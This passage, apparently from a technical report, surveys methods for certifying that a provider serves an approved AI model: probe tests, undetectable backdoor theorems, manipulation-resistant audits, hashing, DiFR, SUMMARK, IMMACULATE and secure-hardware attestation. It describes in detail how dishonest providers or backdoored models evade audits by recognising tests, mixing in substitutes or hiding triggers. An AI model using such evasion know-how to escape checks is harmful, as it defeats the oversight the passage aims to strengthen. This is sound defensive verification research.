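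Suppose the provider sends 10% of users' requests to a substitute whose answers are unmistakable. If it sends probes there at the same rate, 29 probes have a 95% chance of exposing the substitute. If it sends only 1% of probes there, the chance falls to 25%. If it sends none, the test's power equals its false-alarm rate, however many probes the certifier uses. A clean run puts an upper bound on the substitution rate for probes, and the certifier needs a separate reason to believe that the rate is the same for users.

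### Which detection methods held up

Cai and colleagues (2025) compared how detection methods perform against a provider that serves a quantized copy, mixes the copy's answers with the original's, uses the original for test questions it recognises, or limits what its service reveals. The table gives their results for quantized copies and the main weakness of each method.

| Method | Result with quantized copies | Main weakness |
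|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to recognise each model's writing | 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% | cannot tell the copy from the original at all |
| Asking the model what it is | under 5% success on questions about size or precision | a system prompt can change the answer |
| Model equality testing | power below 20% for smaller models, higher for larger ones | mixing in the original's answers |
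| Benchmark scores | usually close to the original's | honest answers to known questions |
| Log probabilities | the strongest signal of the five | the provider can withhold them |

The classifiers failed even with 10,000 training answers from each version of a model. The same approach is about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series, so it can catch a crude substitution.

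Benchmarks were little better at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit copy. A 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the copy scored higher than the original, 33.2% against 29.6%. The clearest loss was on a mathematics test, where an 8-billion-weight model fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

Model equality testing had some power to detect quantized 70-billion-parameter models when the quantized copy answered every request. When the copy answered only 20% of requests, the power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

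A provider that uses the original model to answer known benchmark questions will get the original's score, whatever model it serves to everyone else. No experiment is needed to show this. The same applies to log probabilities if the provider returns genuine values for the requests it recognises. Cai and colleagues conclude that log probabilities are the best of the software methods but still not accurate enough. They base this on comparisons across processors and serving programs, and don't give a detection rate to compare with the other methods' figures.

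No method in the study worked in all four situations. A certifier that requires log probabilities for approval should require them for every request, including those from ordinary customers, so that the provider can't supply them only to the certifier.

### Differences too small for the budget

A provider can make the difference small without recognising any probes, as in the 20% mixture. When a substitute answers a fifth of the requests, a test of averages needs about 25 times as many samples as it would under full replacement.

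More recent methods also have trouble with low substitution rates. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on obscure factual questions and simulates partial substitution for eight pairs of models. After two rounds of questions, the test reached 95% power at substitution rates of 15% to 34% for cheap substitutes, and 22% to 55% for substitutes of the same class as the original.

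*IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, assumes that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of requests and can't tell the auditor from a normal user. *API-TAIL* describes low substitution rates as the economically relevant case, because they save the provider money while leaving most answers unchanged.

However, a provider that substitutes less often also saves less. Even if the substitute cost nothing to run, replacing 1% of answers would save at most about 1% of the cost of serving the model. If 300 probes that clearly distinguish the two models detect no substitution, and the provider treats probes like other requests, it has little money to gain from any remaining substitution.

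This is reassuring only if the worry is cost-cutting. If the 1% consisted of medical questions, a worse model could do a lot of harm. Aiming probes at medicine would raise the share answered by the worse model from 1% to as much as 100%, which helps much more than sending more probes.

### A difference that no efficient tester can find

Targeting the probes or running more of them may still not find an input on which the provider has hidden a difference. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model can contain a backdoor whose triggers are infeasible to find by trying one input after another.

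Their theorem is about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as "approve" and "reject" for loan applications. Whatever procedure trained the classifier, somebody can alter it and keep a secret key. With the key, they can slightly change any input so that the altered classifier gives a different answer. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, where "efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

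The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof uses digital signatures, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, forging a valid signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many genuine ones. The argument then goes as follows:

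1. The altered classifier contains the original one and a signature check that uses the public key.
2. It reads each input as a message with a signature attached. If the signature is invalid, which it almost always is, the classifier gives the original answer.
3. The answer can differ from the original's only if the signature is valid.
4. A tester who found an input with a different answer would therefore have found a valid signature without the secret key.
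5. If an efficient tester could do this, the same procedure would forge signatures, which contradicts the assumption.

In the language of hypothesis testing, if h is the original classifier, h′ the altered one and A any efficient test that only sends queries, then

|Pr(A flags h′) − Pr(A flags h)| ≤ a negligible amount

where "negligible" means that the amount shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length. The test's power is therefore practically equal to its false-alarm rate.

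The paper's simpler introductory version uses a secret string of n bits instead of signatures. Any given input triggers the change with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. If n is 128, a tester who had sent a billion probes every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 billion of finding a difference.

Signatures add protection against a tester who can read the altered model. The weights of the one-neuron lock described earlier reveal its secret text. The signature version contains only the public key, so a tester could study the whole altered model and still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. They might well notice the signature check, though, because the construction doesn't hide it.

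### What the theorem does not show

The theorem proves that such alterations are possible, but it gives no evidence that they are common or that anyone has made one to a deployed model.

It also doesn't help a provider that wants to save money. Everyone without the key gets the original model's answers, so the provider still has to do all the computation that produces them. A cheaper model answers some ordinary requests differently, and a certifier can find those differences by sending ordinary requests. The theorem matters when someone wants secret control over particular decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a contractor that builds a bank's loan classifier and then sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

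In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the result to language models and to testers who can read the weights. They assume that the developer scrambles every finished model with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that prevents anyone from telling which of two equivalent programs a scrambled program came from. They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical".

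Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, work with real image classifiers, including transformers. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish their altered weights from the original weights with random noise added, provided that sparse PCA, a standard statistical problem, is as hard as researchers believe. In their experiments, three existing detection tools did little better than guessing.

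This result concerns people who download a model from a stranger and have no clean copy to compare it with, whereas a certifier has the approved classifier. The altered classifiers lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, and a loss of 1.5 points means that at least 1.5% of answers changed. If answers don't vary randomly, a certifier would need about 200 ordinary probes for a 95% chance of finding a changed answer. The 2026 work is more practical than the 2022 theorem, but it hides only the purpose of a change, not the change itself.

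### Theory of audits under manipulation

Researchers in a related field study what an auditor can prove about a provider willing to deceive. Most of this work concerns fairness, for example whether a lender approves men and women at similar rates. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) covers the case of a platform that changes its answers to a regulator but not its answers to users.

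Questions alone give the auditor limited assurance. Godinot, Tredan and Taïani (2024), in *Under manipulations, are there AI models harder to audit?*, let the provider change its model after the audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the questions already asked. They show that if the provider's type of model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions beats picking them at random. This is the fault domain problem again, because when the domain contains every possible function, the auditor can't use the answers to some inputs to infer the rest.

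Providers also lose very little accuracy by choosing a more flexible model. Godinot's thesis compared the most accurate models with those that left the provider the most room to manipulate, across four model families and three datasets. The difference in accuracy was below 1% in nearly every case. These were small models for tabular data, but large language models are hardly less flexible.

An auditor with cases whose true outcomes are known can check whether the platform's answers are plausible as well as fair. This limits how far the platform can distort its answers before the distortion becomes obvious. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the auditor must keep this knowledge private, because a platform that knows which dataset the auditor will use can easily produce answers that pass both checks.

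A certifier who has the approved model can calculate how likely every answer should be, but this doesn't solve the problem of test recognition. A provider that has substituted another model still has the approved one, and can use it to give genuine answers whenever it recognises a test. By contrast, a lender that would otherwise fail a fairness audit may have no fair model available, so it has to invent answers, which can look implausible.

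Another approach is to hide which questions count. In an ordinary fairness audit, very few false answers are enough to change the result. Suppose an auditor asks about 200 men and 200 women and accepts a gap of up to 5 percentage points between their approval rates. If the true gap is 6 points, the provider can pass by changing two answers. In general it has to change at least

m = (d − ε) · n_min

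answers, where d is the true gap, ε the permitted gap and n_min the size of the smaller group.

Godinot and colleagues have the provider commit to answers for a much larger set of questions. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to read some of the answers without revealing which. The auditor also includes a few check questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public service. If there are k check questions, each has a probability q of going unrecognised, and the provider has changed m of its n answers, the auditor catches at least one change with probability

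1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

With five check questions and q = 0.8, the auditor in the ordinary audit has only a 2% chance of detecting that the provider changed two answers. If the auditor instead draws its 400 questions secretly from a set of 2,000 with equal numbers of men and women, the provider has to change at least ten answers to bring the gap in the whole set down to 5 points. Ten changes in 2,000 are as hard to detect as two in 400. But the gap in a random sample can be larger than the gap in the whole set, so a provider that wants to pass reliably has to change more answers, which makes detection more likely. In calculations for three real datasets, Godinot and colleagues found that hiding the selection often roughly doubled the chance of detection, although in some of those cases the permitted gap was too small for their formula to guarantee that the provider would pass.

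The check questions are the important part of this method for a certifier. The provider knows that all 2,000 questions belong to an audit, so it could answer every one with the approved model. Comparing the answers with those that ordinary customers receive helps with this problem, but hiding the selection doesn't.

### Making tests look like ordinary use

The simplest way for certifiers to make a test harder to recognise is to keep the probes secret and replace them often. Fang and colleagues show that fresh probes can take very few resources to produce. They ask the approved model for obscure facts with numerical answers and keep the questions that it answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. Other models tend to give different wrong answers.

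On questions of this kind, four reference models repeated their own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time. The test caught all 155 full substitutions that could have benefited a provider, with no false alarms in 16 trials of unchanged models. Creating 3,696 questions for six models cost $7.07, so a certifier can afford to use each question once. The test still caught every substitution tried when the questions were reworded in four ways, but it offers no guarantee against a provider that can recognise the probes perfectly.

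Probes should also resemble ordinary requests, which is why Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test to send each natural prompt only once. Some of the cheapest monitoring methods don't meet this requirement. Sending the letter "x" every hour detects unannounced updates very well, but hardly any customer does that, so a provider could easily recognise the test. Harmful prompts from a public collection such as JailbreakBench are also easy to recognise. A certifier can keep using both methods to catch accidents and intruders, but it needs newly written prompts to test a provider it doesn't trust.

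A provider that knows which account belongs to the certifier can recognise a test even when the prompts look natural. The certifier should therefore buy access as ordinary customers do, at several price levels. Fang and colleagues tested seven resellers that sold the same Claude models at two prices, and flagged Claude Opus 4.6 at five of them on the cheaper tier but at only one on the more expensive tier. The test can't show why the answers differed, but a certifier who had bought only the expensive tier would have missed most of these cases.

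The most direct way to avoid test recognition is to check recorded user traffic instead of sending tests. Volunteers share their past requests and the answers they received, and the certifier checks those answers against the approved model. The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* suit this because they need only one answer per prompt. If the approved model is closed, the certifier can send the volunteers' prompts from its known account and test whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. A difference would suggest that the provider treats the certifier specially, although an update between the volunteers' requests and the certifier's could also explain it.

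Godinot describes asking users for their interactions as the easiest case for an auditor, but notes that auditors usually send queries instead because of privacy and computing costs. The users' records must include the settings and any system prompt, or a service running the approved model could appear to fail. Volunteers may not be typical users, and the provider must not know who they are.

| Reply | Test recognition | Small differences | Hidden inputs |
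|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, fresh probes | prevents recognition of known questions | no effect | no effect |
| Prompts that resemble ordinary use | prevents recognition of unusual content | can hurt, since the most sensitive prompts often look odd | no effect |
| Ordinary accounts | prevents recognition of the customer | no effect | no effect |
| Recorded user traffic | leaves no test to recognise | helps, by supplying many more answers | almost no effect |

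None of these replies solves the problem of hidden inputs. They change who sends a prompt or how it looks, but the 2022 theorem covers every efficient way of choosing prompts without the key. Recorded traffic would contain a triggering input only if someone with the key had used it and volunteered the record. The provider's complete logs might contain one, but the certifier would have to trust the provider to hand them over intact. A certifier who could compare the served weights and code with the approved ones would not need to find a triggering input.

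## Evidence from inside the deployment

A certifier can compare the served weights with the approved ones using a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Changing a single bit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The certifier hashes the approved files and the provider's files, then checks that the strings match. Hashing takes one pass over the data, or a little over two minutes for a 140-gigabyte model at a gigabyte per second.

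Matching hashes rule out any change to the files since approval, including the addition of an undetectable backdoor. A backdoor already in the approved model would not affect the match. The certifier should also hash the serving code and the other items recorded at approval, such as the chat template.

Hashes work for closed models too. The developer can append a secret random string to the weights, hash the result, and publish the hash as a commitment. The commitment reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later claim to have committed to different ones.

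A hash can confirm that a provider has an exact copy of the approved model on disk, but the provider can still answer requests with something else. Showing that the answers come from that copy requires more cooperation from the provider.

### When the served copy is a conversion

Hashes also differ when the provider serves a permitted 4-bit copy of the 16-bit weights the auditor examined. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that signing the 4-bit file doesn't solve this. A signature shows who made the copy, but a dishonest converter can sign a tampered one. The certifier has to repeat the conversion from the approved weights and compare the results.

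This works only if repeating the conversion produces exactly the same bytes. Ordinary software largely meets that standard. For example, over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, pass its rebuild tests. Quantized models have not reached it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and none recorded enough about the build for someone else to repeat it with certainty. The original weights and calibration data were available for at most 148 of them.

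The missing details turned out to be small. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, half of them 4-bit. Using only the published descriptions, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files. They then added two details:

- the exact recipe, which says how many bits each part of the model gets;
- a compiler setting that decides whether the processor merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice.

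With these, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 processor.

The provider must also hand over the calibration file, a set of statistics the converter uses to determine which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recalculated it from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Supplying all this is a very small burden for a provider. Turning off the merged operation made the 4-bit results agree across processors and had no measurable effect on quality in their test.

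A rebuilt copy can match the served model exactly even when the served model behaves worse than the full-precision original. Someone could design full-precision weights that behave well until they are quantized, even if the quantization is done correctly. It is safest for the auditor to examine the quantized copy itself and record its hash, which also makes the rebuild unnecessary.

### Proving that two networks agree

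If the auditor examined only the original, the certifier would ideally prove that the converted network behaves the same way on every input. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, define three versions of this goal for networks f and f′:

- strict equivalence: f(x) = f′(x) for every input x;
- tolerance-based equivalence: the distance between f(x) and f′(x) is below ε for every x;
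- top-answer equivalence: both networks give the same output the highest score for every x.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. The certifier writes both networks as equations and adds the condition that their outputs differ by at least ε. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the networks are equivalent within the tolerance ε. If it finds one, the solution gives an input on which the networks differ too much.

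Suppose the approved network is a single neuron, max(0, 1.30x − 0.20), and quantization rounds it to max(0, 1.25x − 0.25), with x between 0 and 1. The largest difference between their outputs is 0.10, at x = 1. With a tolerance of ε = 0.15, the solver finds no input where the outputs differ by at least ε, which proves the networks equivalent within that tolerance. With ε = 0.08, it could return x = 0.6, where the outputs are 0.58 and 0.50.

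Checking equivalence is hard because each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Eleftheriadis and colleagues report that their method could not handle even the usual networks for recognising handwritten digits. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove that checking top-answer equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for tolerance-based equivalence. A mismatch is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can rule out every mismatch in time that grows only polynomially with network size.

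Geometric methods avoid many of the combinations by calculating bounds. In the example, the approved neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.10 and the rounded one's between 0 and 1.00. Those ranges alone would allow a difference of up to 1.10. Tracking the difference directly lowers the bound to 0.10, because the difference before the ReLU step is 0.05x + 0.05, which is never more than 0.10, and ReLU can't increase it.

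Teuber and colleagues do this layer by layer with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. They track one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between the networks. If the final bound is too loose, the program splits the input region and tries again. On small networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, the method was typically over 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier.

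Tracking the difference didn't help with top-answer equivalence, and the paper argues that no method of this kind would. The method also covers only plain ReLU networks, so it could help a certifier with a small classifier, such as a loan model, but not with a language model.

Checking equivalence scales much better when the weights are the same and only the serving software has changed, because the certifier can compare the two programs' steps instead of their behaviour on every input. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, built EMERGE, a tool that does this for vLLM and Transformers, another widely used program for running models. EMERGE runs both programs on the same input, looks for intermediate results that agree, and works out a rule that would explain each agreement. It then checks each rule with an SMT solver where possible and with random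 tests otherwise.

EMERGE took 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 model and just under six minutes for a Mistral model with 12 billion weights. It found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight that nobody had reported, including vLLM's omission of a step that Qwen1 needs for long texts. Two of the three bugs it missed were in code that the test inputs never reached. A pass is not a full proof, because EMERGE checks some rules only by random testing.

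### Recomputing answers with a shared seed

A certifier can repeat the calculation to check whether the approved weights produced an answer. Numerical noise prevents an exact comparison, but *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure how far an answer departs from the one the approved model should have given. The provider must let users set the random seed and must disclose how it uses the seed to sample tokens. Services that run unmodified vLLM can already do both.

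The method relies on a common way of sampling. The software uses the seed to generate a random number g_i for every token i, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total, z_i + T·g_i. Over many seeds, this gives the same probabilities as softmax, but for any one seed the choice is almost fixed. The certifier then does the following:

1. Feed the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the approved model, which calculates the scores at every position in a single pass.
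2. Regenerate the random numbers from the seed and find the token with the highest total at each position.
3. Subtract the total of the token that the provider returned from that highest total. The gap is 0 if the two tokens are the same.
4. Cap very large gaps, average over many tokens, and compare the result with the average for honest deployments.

For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the seed gives random numbers of 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, the totals at temperature 1 are 2.1, 1.9 and −0.3. The provider should then return the first token. If it returned the second, the gap is 0.2, which numerical noise might explain. If it returned the third, the gap is 2.4, which is almost certainly too large to be noise. A mismatch at one token doesn't affect the later comparisons, because the certifier continues from the provider's own text each time.

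More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest set-ups. The table shows the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. "8-bit cache" means storing the model's intermediate results for earlier text at lower precision.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
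|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

These figures slightly overstate how well the method works for a certifier who needs few false alarms. The AUC for the 8-bit cache at 1,000 tokens falls to 0.72 when only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1% are counted. The small change in temperature was hard to detect because Karvonen and colleagues accepted several kinds of hardware as legitimate, and this model varied a lot between them. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change when the certifier used the same hardware as the provider.

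Comparing distributions is a looser check because it accepts any answers the approved model could plausibly have produced, and a dishonest provider can exploit this. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model until its answers had the same average log probability as the original's. A detector based on that average then did little better than guessing, but DiFR still identified the change. DiFR also needs only one pass through the model per answer, while the rank-based test needs 100 locally generated answers per prompt.

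At temperature 0, the seed doesn't matter, so a certifier can use the method on open models without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked about 500,000 tokens from each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could cheat this temperature-0 check by serving the approved model only at that temperature.

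The method also works on recorded user traffic if customers save the seed with each answer. The certifier still needs the approved weights. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

Providers can make detection much faster by sending more data. In Activation-DiFR, the provider compresses the model's internal values for each token into a few numbers and sends them with the answer. Two tokens were then enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. This variant doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens, because a provider could write any text and then run the approved model over it to get the right numbers. Doing so would cancel the savings from using a cheaper model, so the variant works best against cost-cutting.

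### A secret signal in the reasoning summary

Many reasoning models hide their full reasoning and show users a short summary. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, published in October 2026, presents SUMMARK, a method that uses this summary to carry a secret signal. The provider must agree to run a small add-on from the auditor.

Before deployment, the auditor chooses a secret set of tokens for each approved model, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains the add-on to make the model's summaries favour them. To check a summary later, the auditor counts the secret tokens and calculates

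Z = (C − μ) / σ

where C is the count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. Suppose genuine summaries of 200 tokens contain 100 secret ones on average, with a standard deviation of 7. A summary with only 60 scores −5.7, which strongly suggests that another model wrote it.

The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights at a false-alarm rate of 1%. SUMMARK detected 97.5% of substituted summaries on general questions and over 99.9% on mathematics and programming. It detected quantization less consistently, catching at least 91% of 8-bit summaries from three of the models but between 4% and 45% from the smallest, depending on the subject.

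SUMMARK's main advantage is that the auditor doesn't need the model's weights, scores or logs after the initial set-up, so it could suit closed models. But a pass certifies only the summary, so a provider could use the approved model to summarise an answer that a cheaper model wrote. It could also train a substitute to imitate the summaries, and such substitutes passed the test up to 63% of the time. An honest provider could also fail if it rewrites its summaries, since rewriting lowered detection of the signal to 57% in the worst case. The provider must also be able to run the add-on without copying it, which requires a protected system that the paper assumes but doesn't supply.

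### Proofs of computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove to anyone that a particular answer came from the committed weights, without revealing them. This would remove most of the need for trust. Checking the proof takes far less computation than repeating the original calculation.

The proof is hard to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Another, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds for each pass through the 13-billion-weight version, so proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take more than 18 days. These figures date from late 2025 or earlier, but in 2026 *IMMACULATE* still described such proofs as impractical for real services. Existing systems also require whole-number arithmetic, which current AI processors handle inefficiently, so a provider would have to change how it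 runs the model.

IMMACULATE reduces the cost by proving only a small random sample of answers. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of the approved model.
2. For every request, the provider saves the scores behind each token and returns a commitment to them with the answer.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and asks for a proof.
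4. The provider reruns the committed model at full precision, forcing it to follow the same tokens, and proves how far the saved scores are from the recalculated ones.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many tokens show a large distance.

The order matters because the provider commits to the scores before it learns that a request was an audit. Forcing the rerun to follow the same tokens keeps rounding errors small. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 on 0.017% of tokens when the provider served the model honestly in BF16. The share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit weights and to 11% with an 8-billion-weight substitute. The method can also catch a provider that bills for hidden reasoning tokens the model never produced, which no test of the visible answer can do.

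With a threshold that flags at most about one honest answer in 100,000, the test caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers generated at 8-bit precision and at least 42% of those from a smaller model. An auditor can make up for the low rates by checking many answers. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 answers a day and rejects the provider if more than three are flagged. An honest provider has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of failing on a given day. If 10% of requests deviate and the test catches 1% of those, the provider fails on about a third of days and almost certainly at least once within a month.

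The guarantee weakens quickly below that 10%. If only 1% of requests deviated, the same rule would catch the provider on about one day in 3,800, unless the deviations were easier to spot. For example, a provider that sent 1% of requests to the much smaller Llama model would be caught on more than 99% of days.

Saving and committing the scores reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. Generating 3,000 proofs would add little work for a provider that handles a billion requests a day, but for one that handles a million, it would take longer than answering all the day's requests. Smaller providers would need less frequent audits.

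IMMACULATE's prototype reruns the model inside a protected area of an Intel processor instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof, so the auditor still has to trust the hardware. A purely cryptographic proof would make each audit considerably slower.

A valid proof can also establish the wrong thing. Some schemes prove that a hidden model reached a certain accuracy on a fixed audit dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can defeat many of these schemes by designing the training data. In one demonstration, the certified model was over 99% accurate on the audit dataset but under 30% accurate on fresh examples of the same kind.

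The cryptography worked correctly in this attack, since the model did score 99%, but the scheme was flawed because the provider could prepare for the test. Choosing the test examples at random after the provider has committed to the weights would prevent this. Luck and colleagues propose a general design for such schemes and prove that it meets a stricter definition of security. A certifier whose auditor has examined the model directly is less exposed to this attack, because the proof then only has to show that the served model has the committed weights.

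### Secure hardware and remote attestation

Secure hardware offers evidence about every answer at a much lower cost. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change through software. Remote attestation is the processor's signed report on what it has loaded there. Cai and colleagues set up a language-model service of this kind, with the following chain of evidence:

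1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and hashes the core of its operating system and its start-up files.
2. A program in those start-up files checks the disk, which brings the rest of the software into the chain.
3. The serving program hashes the model's weights and compares them with the expected value.
4. The graphics processor, which does most of the calculation, joins through an encrypted connection and protects its own memory.
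5. The serving program creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The signed report covers the public key, and the private key never leaves the protected area.
6. The user checks the signature on the report, compares the hashes with the approved ones, and connects using that public key.

The last two steps connect the file to the answers, because only the program described in the report can use the private key. If Prime Intellect had used such a system, the intruder's modified weights would have failed the check in step 3.

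Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. Throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, with 64 requests at a time, and by 15.4% with a single request. *IMMACULATE* cites an overhead of about 20% for the same processor, so the overhead depends on the workload. Equipment may be the larger expense, since only certain Nvidia processors support the feature, and providers that use other companies' chips would have to redesign their systems.

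Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it works as it should, so someone has to review the serving program, which in practice means publishing it. The model can stay private, but then users can check only that its hash never changes, and the auditor has to confirm that the hash belongs to the approved model.

The attestation report also covers only one machine, so a provider could send the certifier to an attested server and everyone else to an ordinary one. This is another form of test recognition. The best protection is for customers' software to check the report each time it connects and refuse to continue if the check fails.

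Attestation moves trust from the provider to the chip maker, and researchers have found ways to break attestation. In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory to extract the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report about which software is running. Chip makers generally say their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks like this one.

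Physical attacks are a bigger problem for a certifier than for most users of secure hardware, because the provider being examined owns the machines. Attestation is therefore strong evidence that no remote intruder or honest mistake has changed the model, but weaker evidence that the provider hasn't changed it by physically tampering with its own servers. A certifier worried about such tampering could require an independent company to run the data centre, or could inspect and seal the machines.

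### The methods compared

The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they ask of the provider.

| Method | What the provider supplies | What it can catch | What the certifier must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | access to the files | any change to the files | the service uses these files |
| Repeated conversion | recipe, build settings and calibration file | any departure from the permitted conversion | the original weights don't misbehave once rounded, and the service uses the result |
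| Formal equivalence checking | both sets of weights | any input where the outputs differ by more than the tolerance | the service uses the checked network, which must be small |
| EMERGE | the serving code | errors in how the software runs the model | random tests are enough for the parts the solver can't handle |
| DiFR | seeds and the sampling procedure | different weights, precision or sampling in the checked answers | the checked answers are typical of the rest |
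| Activation-DiFR | compressed internal values | different weights or precision in the checked answers | the provider's motive is to save money |
| SUMMARK | summaries written with the auditor's add-on | a different model writing the summary | the same model writes the answer, and the add-on stays secret |
| IMMACULATE | commitments for every answer and proofs on request | substitution, quantization or overbilling on at least 10% of requests | audits look like ordinary requests, and the proof system is sound |
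| Zero-knowledge proof of every answer | a very expensive proof each time | any departure from the committed model | the commitment is to the approved model |
| Remote attestation | secure hardware and reviewable software | different weights or software on the attested machine | the hardware is intact, and every request goes to such a machine |

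## Writing the certificate and keeping it valid

A certifier who has tested a service and seen evidence from inside it knows only what the provider was serving at that time. A useful certificate therefore needs terms covering which changes end it, how often the certifier will recheck the service, and what happens after an alarm. Regulators of other products already have rules for changes after approval, and some of those rules carry over to AI models.

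### What existing approval systems require after a change

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it (European Commission, *Article 43*). A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). A new operating system or software architecture may count as a substantial modification (European Commission, *Recital 128*).

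These rules do not apply yet. In a 2026 amendment, the European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Changing the model can therefore bring an exempt system under the high-risk rules.

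Schnurr considers a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this change counts as substantial depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to describe expected changes broadly, just as they would want a long list of legitimate configurations.

The United States lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance for AI devices asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. If an update follows the plan and passes the tests in it,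 the maker can release it without a new application. Other significant changes need one.

Vehicle rules focus more on the software itself. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer can assign an identification number to the software covered by an approval, and an inspector can read that number through the vehicle's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, with data for checking that the files are intact. The number must change if an update requires a new or extended approval. Separate rules on conformity of production require manufacturers to continue testing samples of what they build, and to test more samples if one fails.

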